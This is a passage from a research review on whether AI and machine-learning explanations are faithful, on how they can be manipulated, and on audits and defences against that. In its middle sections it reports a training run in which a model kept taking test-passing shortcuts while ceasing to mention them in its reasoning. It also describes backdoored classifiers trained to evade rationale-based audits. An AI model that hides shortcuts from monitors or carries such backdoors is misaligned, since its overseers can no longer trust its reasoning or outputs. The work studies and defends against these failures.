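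Planted cues reveal failures, but not how informative an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by testing whether an explanation helps others predict the model's behaviour. They gave a model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are their accuracies without and with the explanation, its score is the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

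$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3, because it adds 9 of the 30 missing percentage points. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decision-making that outsiders lack, so they are not pure invention. However, the models gave the explanation before or after the answer at random, so the scores don't show how well explanations given only after the answer would do.

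Even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the prediction errors uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men, which shows that its decision depended on gender even though the stated principle was neutral.

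This doesn't seem typical of how the models treat protected characteristics. In an income-prediction task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second person differed in sex or race, but about 1.4 times as likely when education differed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding social bias.

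A model can also explain its own decision by writing a counterfactual, a version of the input rewritten to change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts the counterfactual as faithful only if the model's answer changes on the rewritten input.

### Penalising what the model writes

During training, a developer might be tempted to penalise reasoning that openly discusses cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

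Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run that did not produce any model Google released, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

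In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Developers who reward image models for heatmaps that experts approve of may accidentally produce this kind of result, which Heo and colleagues' lazy developer sought deliberately.

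At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly 64% of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak and many co-authors, recommends monitoring written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile. Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's model Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The 2025 paper, which OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored, had asked developers to report such changes.

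### Explaining another system's decisions

A language model can fluently explain another system's mistake without identifying it as a mistake. For *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation every hour. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each received the program's estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, then wrote a one-sentence explanation for the operator.

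Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten hours, as an attacker with control of a sensor might. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, but none of the 30 explanations indicated a problem. At one point, true demand was 52,180 megawatts and the reading was 52,780. GPT-4o called the increase in generation a routine response to rising demand, which was a fair description of what the program had done with false data. It is unclear whether anyone could have spotted the problem from the same figures, since the program's estimates were normally off by about 403 megawatts. Raval and colleagues did not compare the language models with a simple statistical alarm.

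They also chose 20 cases for each language model in which the program had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner had a better option. In the prompt, they presented the action as a deliberate choice and asked for the reason. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. The models cited correct numbers but used them to present the mistakes as ways to save money or smooth out demand.

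The prompt strongly encouraged this, and the language models were not given the planner's scores, so Raval and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds. They did not try a neutral prompt that asked whether the action fitted the data, or test whether operators would believe the explanations. The models are also several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence about the risks of this kind of prompt than about what current models can do.

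### Using a bad rationale to find a backdoor

An explanation that doesn't fit the input can help expose tampering. If an attacker has trained a backdoored text classifier only to give a chosen label, the reason it states may have little to do with the text. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use this mismatch to find suspicious inputs. They ask the classifier for a label and a short rationale $r$, and calculate

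$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\ G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\}$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the rationale's content words that occur in the input $x$. $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the rationale's similarity to the closest clause of the input, with rarer words counting for more. If nine of the rationale's ten content words come from the input, $D$ is at most 0.1. The auditor calculates the score for 256 clean texts and flags a new text if it scores higher than about 95% of the clean ones with the same predicted label. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or see the model's weights.

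Liu and Zou tested four kinds of backdoor on two language models with about seven billion parameters each. Without the audit, the attacks worked at least 98.7% of the time. With it, fewer than 2% got through when the task was to classify film reviews, questions or toxic comments. The audit was less effective on news articles, where one kind of backdoor still succeeded 50.3% of the time on one model, though only 1.0% of the time on the other. Across all tasks, the audit flagged at most 3.7% of harmless texts.

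An attacker who expects this audit can train the model's rationale as well as its label, so that the rationale draws on the article. When Liu and Zou tried this on one of the models with news articles, between 69% and 92% of the attacks evaded the audit, even when the auditor accepted false alarms on 10% of harmless articles.

A more demanding audit asks the classifier to quote its evidence. The auditor checks whether the quotations alone lead to the same label, and whether the label changes without them. It also checks whether separate parts of the article receive the same label as the whole. At the same rate of false alarms, 46% to 63% of attacks still went undetected. Accepting false alarms on 20% of harmless articles lowered this only to between 43% and 51%.

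The second audit relies on the compromised model to check its own evidence. Even an exact quotation may not be the reason for the label, and it may contain the trigger. Noppel's disguised backdoors created a similar problem for heatmaps. Liu and Zou recommend sending flagged texts to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically, and hiding the audit's prompts and scores from potential attackers.

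## Can an outsider detect a manipulated explanation?

An outsider can sometimes catch a false explanation because it contradicts the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, citing an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the assessment worked. According to the Vienna administrative court that later heard the case, Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the company disclosed little but claimed that its system had given her an especially good rating. That was hard to reconcile with the refusal, so the court thought the company's account was very probably false. The manipulated explanations that researchers have built are consistent with the decision, so detecting them requires more than one customer's file.

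### What the law requires

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to tell the customer under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, including whether the information had to be detailed enough for her to check that it was true. That court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that customers understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

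The lawyer Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must let customers verify that their data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully. A customer can spot a wrong income in her file, but she can't tell whether the model used her income as the company describes. The Vienna court's expert thought that checking this would require the formula behind the rating, the points it gave for each fact about her, and the points that neighbouring values would have earned. That is much closer to the algorithm than to an explanation most customers could follow. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must still show such material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

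Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds a second right. People can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain its role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring.

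It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the amended *Article 113* delays the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 relies on that classification, a bank could argue that it owes no explanation under the Act until then, even though Article 86 already applies. The GDPR right doesn't depend on the classification.

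In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific main reasons for the refusal, at least on request. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored, but it allows more than one way of picking them. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant got 10 points for income and 10 for debts. People who narrowly passed averaged 20 and 15, so the applicant fell furthest short on income, and that is the main reason by the first method. All applicants averaged 22 and 30, so the main reason by the second method is debts, and the lender could lawfully and accurately give either one.

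### When the two sides want different things

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. Such an explanation would supply evidence for a complaint against the bank, so the bank has a motive to make it unhelpful.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument on the conflict of interest between whoever provides an explanation and whoever receives it. A developer debugging a model wants to know what is wrong with it, and will try another method if the first explanation looks odd. A bank that has refused an applicant would prefer the explanation that is hardest to contest. The bank chooses the method, the settings and the reference data,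 and there is no agreed correct explanation to compare the result with. It can therefore slant its account without stating anything that the applicant could prove false. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model for discrimination directly, and wouldn't need the explanation.

The argument is stronger against treating explanations as proof of good conduct than against treating them as clues, because an examiner with a limited number of tests might still use them to decide what to test. How much an outsider can learn depends on whether they can choose the cases and which answers they can trust.

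### Pooling everyone's explanations

An applicant sees only one decision and its explanation, but a consumer group could collect thousands. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many the group would need to audit the explanations. The auditor in the paper receives the model's decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, but can't choose the cases or see inside the model.

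They treat an explanation of applicant $x$ as a pair: a region $R_x$ around the applicant and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside it. The bank might state, for instance, that it refuses everyone with an income below £32,000 and debts above £10,000. The explanation is consistent if the rule agrees with the model's decisions on other people in the region. Its error is

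$$L(x) = \Pr\big[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\big]$$

where $x'$ is another randomly drawn applicant. The auditor picks a tolerance $\gamma$, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of all explanations whose error is at least that large.

To check an explanation this way, the auditor needs other people who meet its conditions. If a rule has ten unrelated conditions and each fits half of all applicants, the rule covers one applicant in 1,024, so the pool must be large to contain even a handful of them.

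| Conditions in the rule | Share of applicants covered | Pool needed for ten comparisons, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 320 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | about 10.5 million |
| 30 | 1 in about 1.1 billion | about 10.7 billion |

With 30 conditions, the pool would have to be larger than the world's population. The bank can also deliberately shrink its regions. A region containing only the applicant has no error, and the applicant learns nothing from its explanation beyond the decision.

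Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of people in the smallest region the explainer's locality, $\lambda$. They describe an auditor that splits its pool in two and uses the decisions in one half to check the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

people, where $\epsilon_1$ is the leeway on the tolerance and $\epsilon_2$ is the leeway on the final estimate. Halving the region doubles the second term.

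They also prove that no auditor can do much better in general. They construct models for which fewer than roughly $1/\epsilon$ people from the same region, where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two leeways, provide no information about which model the company is using. Comparisons from thousands of regions therefore don't add up to a good overall estimate if each region has too few. As a result, the required pool grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. If the pool is too small, then for any auditor there is some combination of model and explainer for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

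An explanation can cover only a small region even when the bank is honest. In another example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite on the other two. Gradient explanations describe a model by a flat boundary, which can follow a curved surface only across a tiny patch. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that such an explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. That is at most one point in 19,683 for $d = 10$ and one in about 1.2 billion for $d = 20$, and photographs have many thousands of dimensions.

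Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to a model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. Their result concerns guarantees that cover every possible model, and a consumer group may have an easier task. If a bank claims that its rule for rejecting applicants has no exceptions, one approved applicant who fits the rule disproves the claim. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that outsiders can check Anchors, a method that states such rules and tries to make them cover many people, when the data are tables with few columns. SHAP doesn't fit their framework, because a Shapley value doesn't specify a region or a rule that anyone could compare with other decisions.

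Passing the check would not rule out discrimination by the bank either. If everyone who works part-time and earns under £20,000 happens to be a woman, a rule that the bank refuses all such people could be consistent with the decisions of a model that refuses them for being women.

### When explanations help an auditor

An auditor who can choose the cases is in a much stronger position. In *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), the auditor can submit an application for any invented person and receive a decision with an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether changing a feature, such as gender, ever changes a decision when everything else stays the same.

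For a linear model, an outsider can settle this with one counterfactual. The shortest path across a flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction of the model's weights. If the weights are 3 for income and 4 for gender, the nearest counterfactual changes the two in the ratio 3 to 4. If gender has no weight, the counterfactual does not change it. Learning the whole model from decisions alone would take more queries as the number of features grows.

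The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line and letting gender take any numerical value. Wachter and colleagues preferred a different distance measure, under which the smallest change that flips a linear model's decision normally alters only one feature. A counterfactual that left gender unchanged would therefore not show whether the model used it.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the suspect feature on the path and, if it is missing, changes the applicant's details to reach another branch. Using trees of several depths, Yadav and colleagues compared this method with submitting random pairs of applicants who differed only in the suspect feature.

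| Dataset and suspect feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, gender | 9–11 | 160–299 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 2 | 9–17 |
| Credit default, sex | 17–54 | 176–905 |

The largest of these trees had 4,196 nodes, so the saving is substantial. Anchors were less reliable. In the worst case they gave the auditor no information beyond the decision itself, though in tests on census income data typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.

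All of this assumes the company tells the truth. If it answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses, Yadav and colleagues concede that the auditor can't detect it, and they suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are real and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this often takes more queries than auditing without them. To check an anchor, for example, the auditor has to estimate the share of the people it covers for whom it holds. By the bound Yadav and colleagues use, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. If changing gender alters the decision in 1% of pairs, testing about 300 random pairs, or 600 queries, would reveal it with the same confidence. They therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the company is likely to lie.

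This largely agrees with Bordt and colleagues. Explanations save an auditor a lot of work when the company cooperates, but an auditor who suspects fraud is better off testing the decisions themselves.

### Scoring an explanation against real records

An auditor can also try to grade the explanations. Many quality scores measure how much the model's output changes when the features named in an explanation are altered. Because the altered records are artificial, Slack and colleagues' scaffolded models can fool these scores just as they fool LIME and SHAP.

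In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested AXE, a score that uses only real records. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) AXE finds the people most similar to an applicant, using only the features that the explanation ranks highest, and predicts the model's decision on the applicant from its decisions on those people. An explanation scores well if these predictions match the model's decisions. If a bank's model decides by gender, an explanation that ranks gender highest scores better than one that ranks instalments highest, because people of the same gender get the same decision.

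One test of AXE, a method for scoring explanations, used ten manipulated models, made by repeating Slack and colleagues' attack on the same three datasets. For each model, the test compared an explanation naming the feature that really decided the output, race or gender, with explanations naming the decoys. AXE always scored the true explanation higher. A score based on changing the important features failed to do so for three of the ten models, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed for seven. On the German credit data, with a model built to fool LIME, AXE gave the true explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while the score based on changing important features gave them 0.03 and 0.15.

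This is encouraging, because AXE needs only records and decisions, which a consumer group could collect. But Rawal and colleagues designed the score they were testing, wrote the competing explanations by hand, and used only one kind of attack. Their models also decided by race or gender alone, which makes the true explanation unusually easy to recognise, whereas a subtler model might give race a small weight among many others. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the decisions, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it. If the records included each person's title, "Mr" or "Ms" would predict a sexist bank's decisions as well as gender does, and an explanation that named the title instead of gender would get the same score.

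An auditor using AXE can also test the model directly, without waiting for the bank's explanation, by scoring "gender" on how well it predicts the model's decisions.

### Changing the model after the audit

Even if one of these checks succeeds, the company may change its model afterwards. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much a company can change its model after an audit. They study audits of decisions, not explanations, but an explanation doesn't help an applicant if it describes a model the bank has replaced.

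In their set-up, the auditor records the model's decisions on up to $B$ people. Afterwards the company may use any model that gives those people the same decisions. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company would reverse to widen the gap in approval rates between two groups, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. The company can always widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

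whenever $B$ is smaller than $N$. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. To favour men as much as possible, it would approve the 400 refused men and refuse the 400 approved women, so $N$ is 800. If the auditor checks 200 of those 800 people, the other 600 remain, and the gap can grow by 60 points to 80.

The company in this calculation can build any model and knows exactly whose decisions it must preserve. Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation with ordinary logistic regression and neural networks than the formula gives, and checking more people reduced that room. Manipulation would be harder if the auditor kept the list of audited people secret or checked real decisions again after the audit.

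### Inspecting the model, or proving what it did

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see giving auditors more access to the model as the only solution. An auditor with that access could look for a detector in the code, change gender in every record and count the reversed decisions, and run SHAP with reference data they chose themselves. The procedure for trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could give an authority or court some of this access.

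Inspecting the model has limits too. Heo and colleagues retrained a network to produce false heatmaps, and that network contains no detector for an inspector to find. Its weights look ordinary, and nobody can identify the deception by reading them. The inspector would have to run tests and would still need evidence that the inspected model is the one making decisions.

Cryptography can supply that evidence without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and three co-authors, has the bank first publish a commitment, a value that hides the model's weights but can't later be matched to different ones. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without disclosing the weights, that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed model and that the bank ran LIME as specified. For the small neural networks they tested,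 generating a proof took up to about a minute and a half, and checking one took a fraction of a second. That is fast enough for a loan decision but not for a system that must answer immediately, and larger models would take longer.

If customers or regulators checked the proofs, a bank using this system could not attach explanations from a second, fairer model or quietly replace the model after an audit. But it could commit to a scaffolded model from the start. LIME would then run as specified, and the proof would be valid even though the explanation was misleading. The proof also can't show that the model is fair or that the applicant's data are correct.

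### What explanations give away

Releasing more explanations would help auditors, but it would also help people who want to copy the model or learn about its customers. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such attacks. In one, by Milli and colleagues, an attacker copied a network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 with labels alone. In another, an attacker used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with a census-income model about 93% of the time.

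Explanations can also reveal whether somebody's record was in the training data, since models often behave differently on records they were trained on. One attack used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. On a set of home-loan records, it identified 5.13% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. On several other combinations of data and method, it did little better than guessing.

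The most direct risk is to the privacy of the person whose decision is explained. For a linear model, an attacker who knows a feature's weight and average can calculate the applicant's value for that feature from its SHAP value. If income has a weight of −0.01 per £1,000, the average is £40,000 and the SHAP value is 0.1, the applicant earns £10,000 less than the average, or £30,000. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the attacker may get the explanation from a leak or from something the applicant shared, so limiting queries to the bank's system would not prevent this. A consumer group that pooled thousands of explanations would have to protect them as carefully as the applicants' financial records.

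Zero-knowledge proofs keep the model's weights secret, but the applicant still receives the explanation. Yadav and colleagues can audit a linear model with a single counterfactual, and that same counterfactual would reveal the relative size of all the model's weights to a competitor who obtained it.

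## Which defences make explanations harder to manipulate?

An explanation depends on both the model and the method that explains it, so a defence can change either one. Changing the method doesn't affect the model's decisions, and an auditor with enough access can do it without the owner's help. Changing the model means retraining or replacing it, which only the owner can do.

### Smoothing the gradient

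Dombrowski and colleagues propose a defence against their own heatmap manipulations called β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a copy of the network with every ReLU replaced by softplus. The original network still makes the decisions, so its accuracy does not change. According to their curvature theorem, a smaller β lowers the limit on how much a small change to the input can alter the gradient's direction, and they found that a β of about 1 works well. With β-smoothing, their manipulated photographs produced the original heatmaps again with all six explanation methods.

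SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies has nearly the same effect. A single unit $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, with $w$ of length one, shows why. Its gradient is $w$ on one side of the crease and zero on the other. With noise $\epsilon$ from a suitable bell-shaped distribution, the average gradient is $w$ times the chance that the noisy copy lands on the active side:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big] = \frac{w}{1+e^{-\beta\, w\cdot x}} = \nabla\,\text{softplus}_\beta(w\cdot x)$$

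Two inputs that lie 0.1 on either side of the crease have gradients of 0 and $w$. Smoothing with $\beta = 1$ changes these to $0.475w$ and $0.525w$. The equation is exact only for one layer, but the two methods produce similar maps in deeper networks. β-smoothing needs less computation because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad repeats both for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 times.

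The drawback is that the smoothed map describes a different network from the one that makes the decisions. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that at small β, gradient maps start to look like those of other methods, including guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is largely insensitive to the trained weights, so anyone using a very small β should check that the map still depends on what the network learned.

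### Discarding what points off the manifold

Smoothing cannot help with the altered loan model that Anders and colleagues built. That model is a plain weighted sum with no creases, so smoothing would leave its false explanation exactly as it was. Their own remedy is to keep only the part of the explanation that runs along the data manifold. If $h(x)$ is the explanation and $P$ is the projection onto the manifold's directions at $x$, the new explanation is

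$$\hat h(x) = P\,h(x)$$

Two models that agree on all real data must have the same slopes along the manifold, so their projected gradients are identical. In the loan example, real applicants differ only in gender and income, because tax is always 0.4 times income. Raising income by 1 therefore raises tax by 0.4, and together these changes raise the score by 0.1 in both the original and the altered model.

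| Explanation | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered model, gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either model, projected gradient | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Gender's share of the explanation is back to 88%, and the bank's trick has failed.

With real data, the defender has to estimate the manifold first. For pictures of digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. They then used the directions in which the rebuilt picture changes when the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. After projection, the heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. Anders and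 colleagues expect the method to be difficult and take a lot of computing on larger collections such as ImageNet.

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP create fall off the data manifold, so Slack and colleagues' detector could tell them from real records. Several researchers have therefore made the copies more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe three of these methods, all of which weakened the attack. Neighborhood SHAP fills in missing features with values from people similar to the applicant, CLIME lets an expert rule out impossible combinations, and EMaP chooses alterations that preserve the shape of the data. CLIME needs hand-written rules and works only on data in discrete categories. Carmichael and Scheirer found it unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP's results keep the mathematical properties of ordinary SHAP values.

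### The objection to staying on the manifold

In the table for the loan example, the projected explanation gives tax some credit even though the original model puts no weight on it. On-manifold methods can credit a feature that the model never uses because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

The effect can be much larger with SHAP. Suppose a model's score equals the applicant's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average income is 0.5. The data also include tax, which is again 0.4 times income, so an applicant with an income of 0.9 paid 0.36 in tax. Part of the SHAP calculation estimates what the model would predict from the tax figure alone. The usual implementation fills in other people's incomes, which gives an average prediction of 0.5. An on-manifold version uses only the incomes of people who paid 0.36 in tax, so its prediction is 0.9.

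| | Usual SHAP | On-manifold SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with income known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score with tax known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with both known | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit to income | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Credit to tax | 0 | 0.2 |

On-manifold SHAP gives tax half the credit for a decision that tax did not affect. If nearly all the part-time workers in a bank's files were women, the same effect could make a model that looks only at working hours appear to use gender. The effect can also help a dishonest bank hide its use of gender. If a model decides by gender alone, the usual method gives gender all the credit. But if the bank added four columns that each reveal the applicant's gender perfectly, on-manifold SHAP would give gender only a fifth.

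On-manifold explanations use only a model's behaviour on real data, so what the model does with imaginary people can't distort them. For the same reason, they can't distinguish between models that give every real applicant the same result. If every applicant pays 40% of their income in tax, for example, a model that scores people by income and one that scores them by 2.5 times their tax must get the same explanation. An on-manifold explanation is a reasonable way to show which facts about applicants are associated with refusals. To find out whether the model itself uses the gender column, an auditor has to change that column and nothing else, and some of the resulting queries will describe people who don't exist.

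### Checking the model's answers against real people

Carmichael and Scheirer keep LIME and SHAP as they are and look for signs that a second model is answering the queries. The auditor first collects real records and the model's decisions on them. For each altered copy, the auditor finds the most similar real people and measures the typical distance $d_{\text{same}}$ to those who got the same decision as the copy, and $d_{\text{other}}$ to those who got the opposite one. The copy's score is

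$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Suppose that, among the people most like an altered copy, the refused ones are at a distance of 1 from it and the approved ones at a distance of 3. If the model refuses the copy, the score is 0.75. If it approves the copy, the score is 0.25, because the model has treated the copy differently from the real people it most resembles.

To detect an attack, the auditor compares the scores of altered copies with those of real records. The gap is essentially the difference between the two averages. Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on honest and manipulated models, using the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues. For SHAP, the gap was at most 0.00 for honest models and at least 0.12 for manipulated ones, which left plenty of room for a threshold. For LIME, it was as high as 0.11 for an honest model and as low as 0.12 for a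 manipulated one. They could place a threshold between these because they knew which models were manipulated. An auditor with a new dataset would have to guess the threshold, and with LIME could easily guess wrong.

The auditor can also use this score to repair an explanation, by discarding the copies with suspiciously low scores, generating new ones until there are enough, and fitting LIME or SHAP to the copies that remain. The table gives the rank correlation between the resulting explanations and the features the model actually used. The manipulated models in the COMPAS and Communities rows used two decoy features.

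| Dataset and method | No attack | Attack | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The repair worked in every row, and on COMPAS race returned to the top of the list. The measure is evidently rough, though, because on Communities and Crime a repaired explanation of a manipulated model scored higher than an ordinary explanation of an unmanipulated one.

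The main drawback is the extra queries, because the auditor has to replace every discarded copy. The check itself needs little data. On COMPAS it worked almost as well with a tenth of the records, and the detection score stabilised once the auditor used more than about 1,000 altered copies.

### Combining several explainers

An attacker who alters a picture to forge one kind of heatmap may leave the other kinds mostly intact. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, use this to defend against forgery by averaging the maps from several methods. They combined the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP, and tested the defence with Dombrowski and colleagues' attack. An image altered to forge the guided backpropagation map had much less effect on the LRP map. If the three maps are weighted equally, two-thirds of the average still comes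 from genuine maps even when the attacker completely replaces one. An earlier version of the work, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), also found, on a hundred images, that attacks on one method transferred poorly to others.

Averaging explanations takes more computation, and the result is harder to interpret because it mixes different quantities: a gradient is a slope, while an LRP score is a share of the output. Averaging also helps less against someone who controls the model. Anders and colleagues used one manipulated network to forge three gradient-based explanations at once, and averaging those three would not remove the manipulation.

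Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combine LIME and SHAP by multiplying the two values for each feature. They hoped the result would resist attackers with poor detectors, as LIME does, and decline more slowly than LIME against better detectors, as SHAP does. In tests on COMPAS, SHLIME still ranked race first for more than 80% of defendants until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75. Above that score it got worse, though more gradually than LIME.

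That threshold is low. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, the attacker's detector distinguished real COMPAS records from LIME's altered copies with 99% accuracy. Multiplying the two methods' values is also risky, because the product is zero if either value is zero. Slack and colleagues' attack can reduce LIME's weight for race to zero, and SHLIME would then give race no importance, regardless of its SHAP value. Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, and two negative values give a positive product. A feature that contributed to a refusal according to both methods would then seem to have counted in the applicant's favour.

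### Training for stable explanations

The owner of a network can also train it so that its explanations are hard to disturb. Baniecki and Biecek trace this approach to work by Chen and colleagues in 2019, called robust attribution regularisation. In outline, training minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big\|$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $y$ is the correct label and $h$ is the integrated-gradients explanation. At each step, the program searches for the small alteration $\delta$ that changes the explanation most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that change. This search slows training.

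A curvature penalty avoids the search. For a small alteration, the change in the gradient is approximately $H(x)\,\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the network's second derivatives, so training can penalise the size of $H$ directly:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\|H(x)\|^2$$

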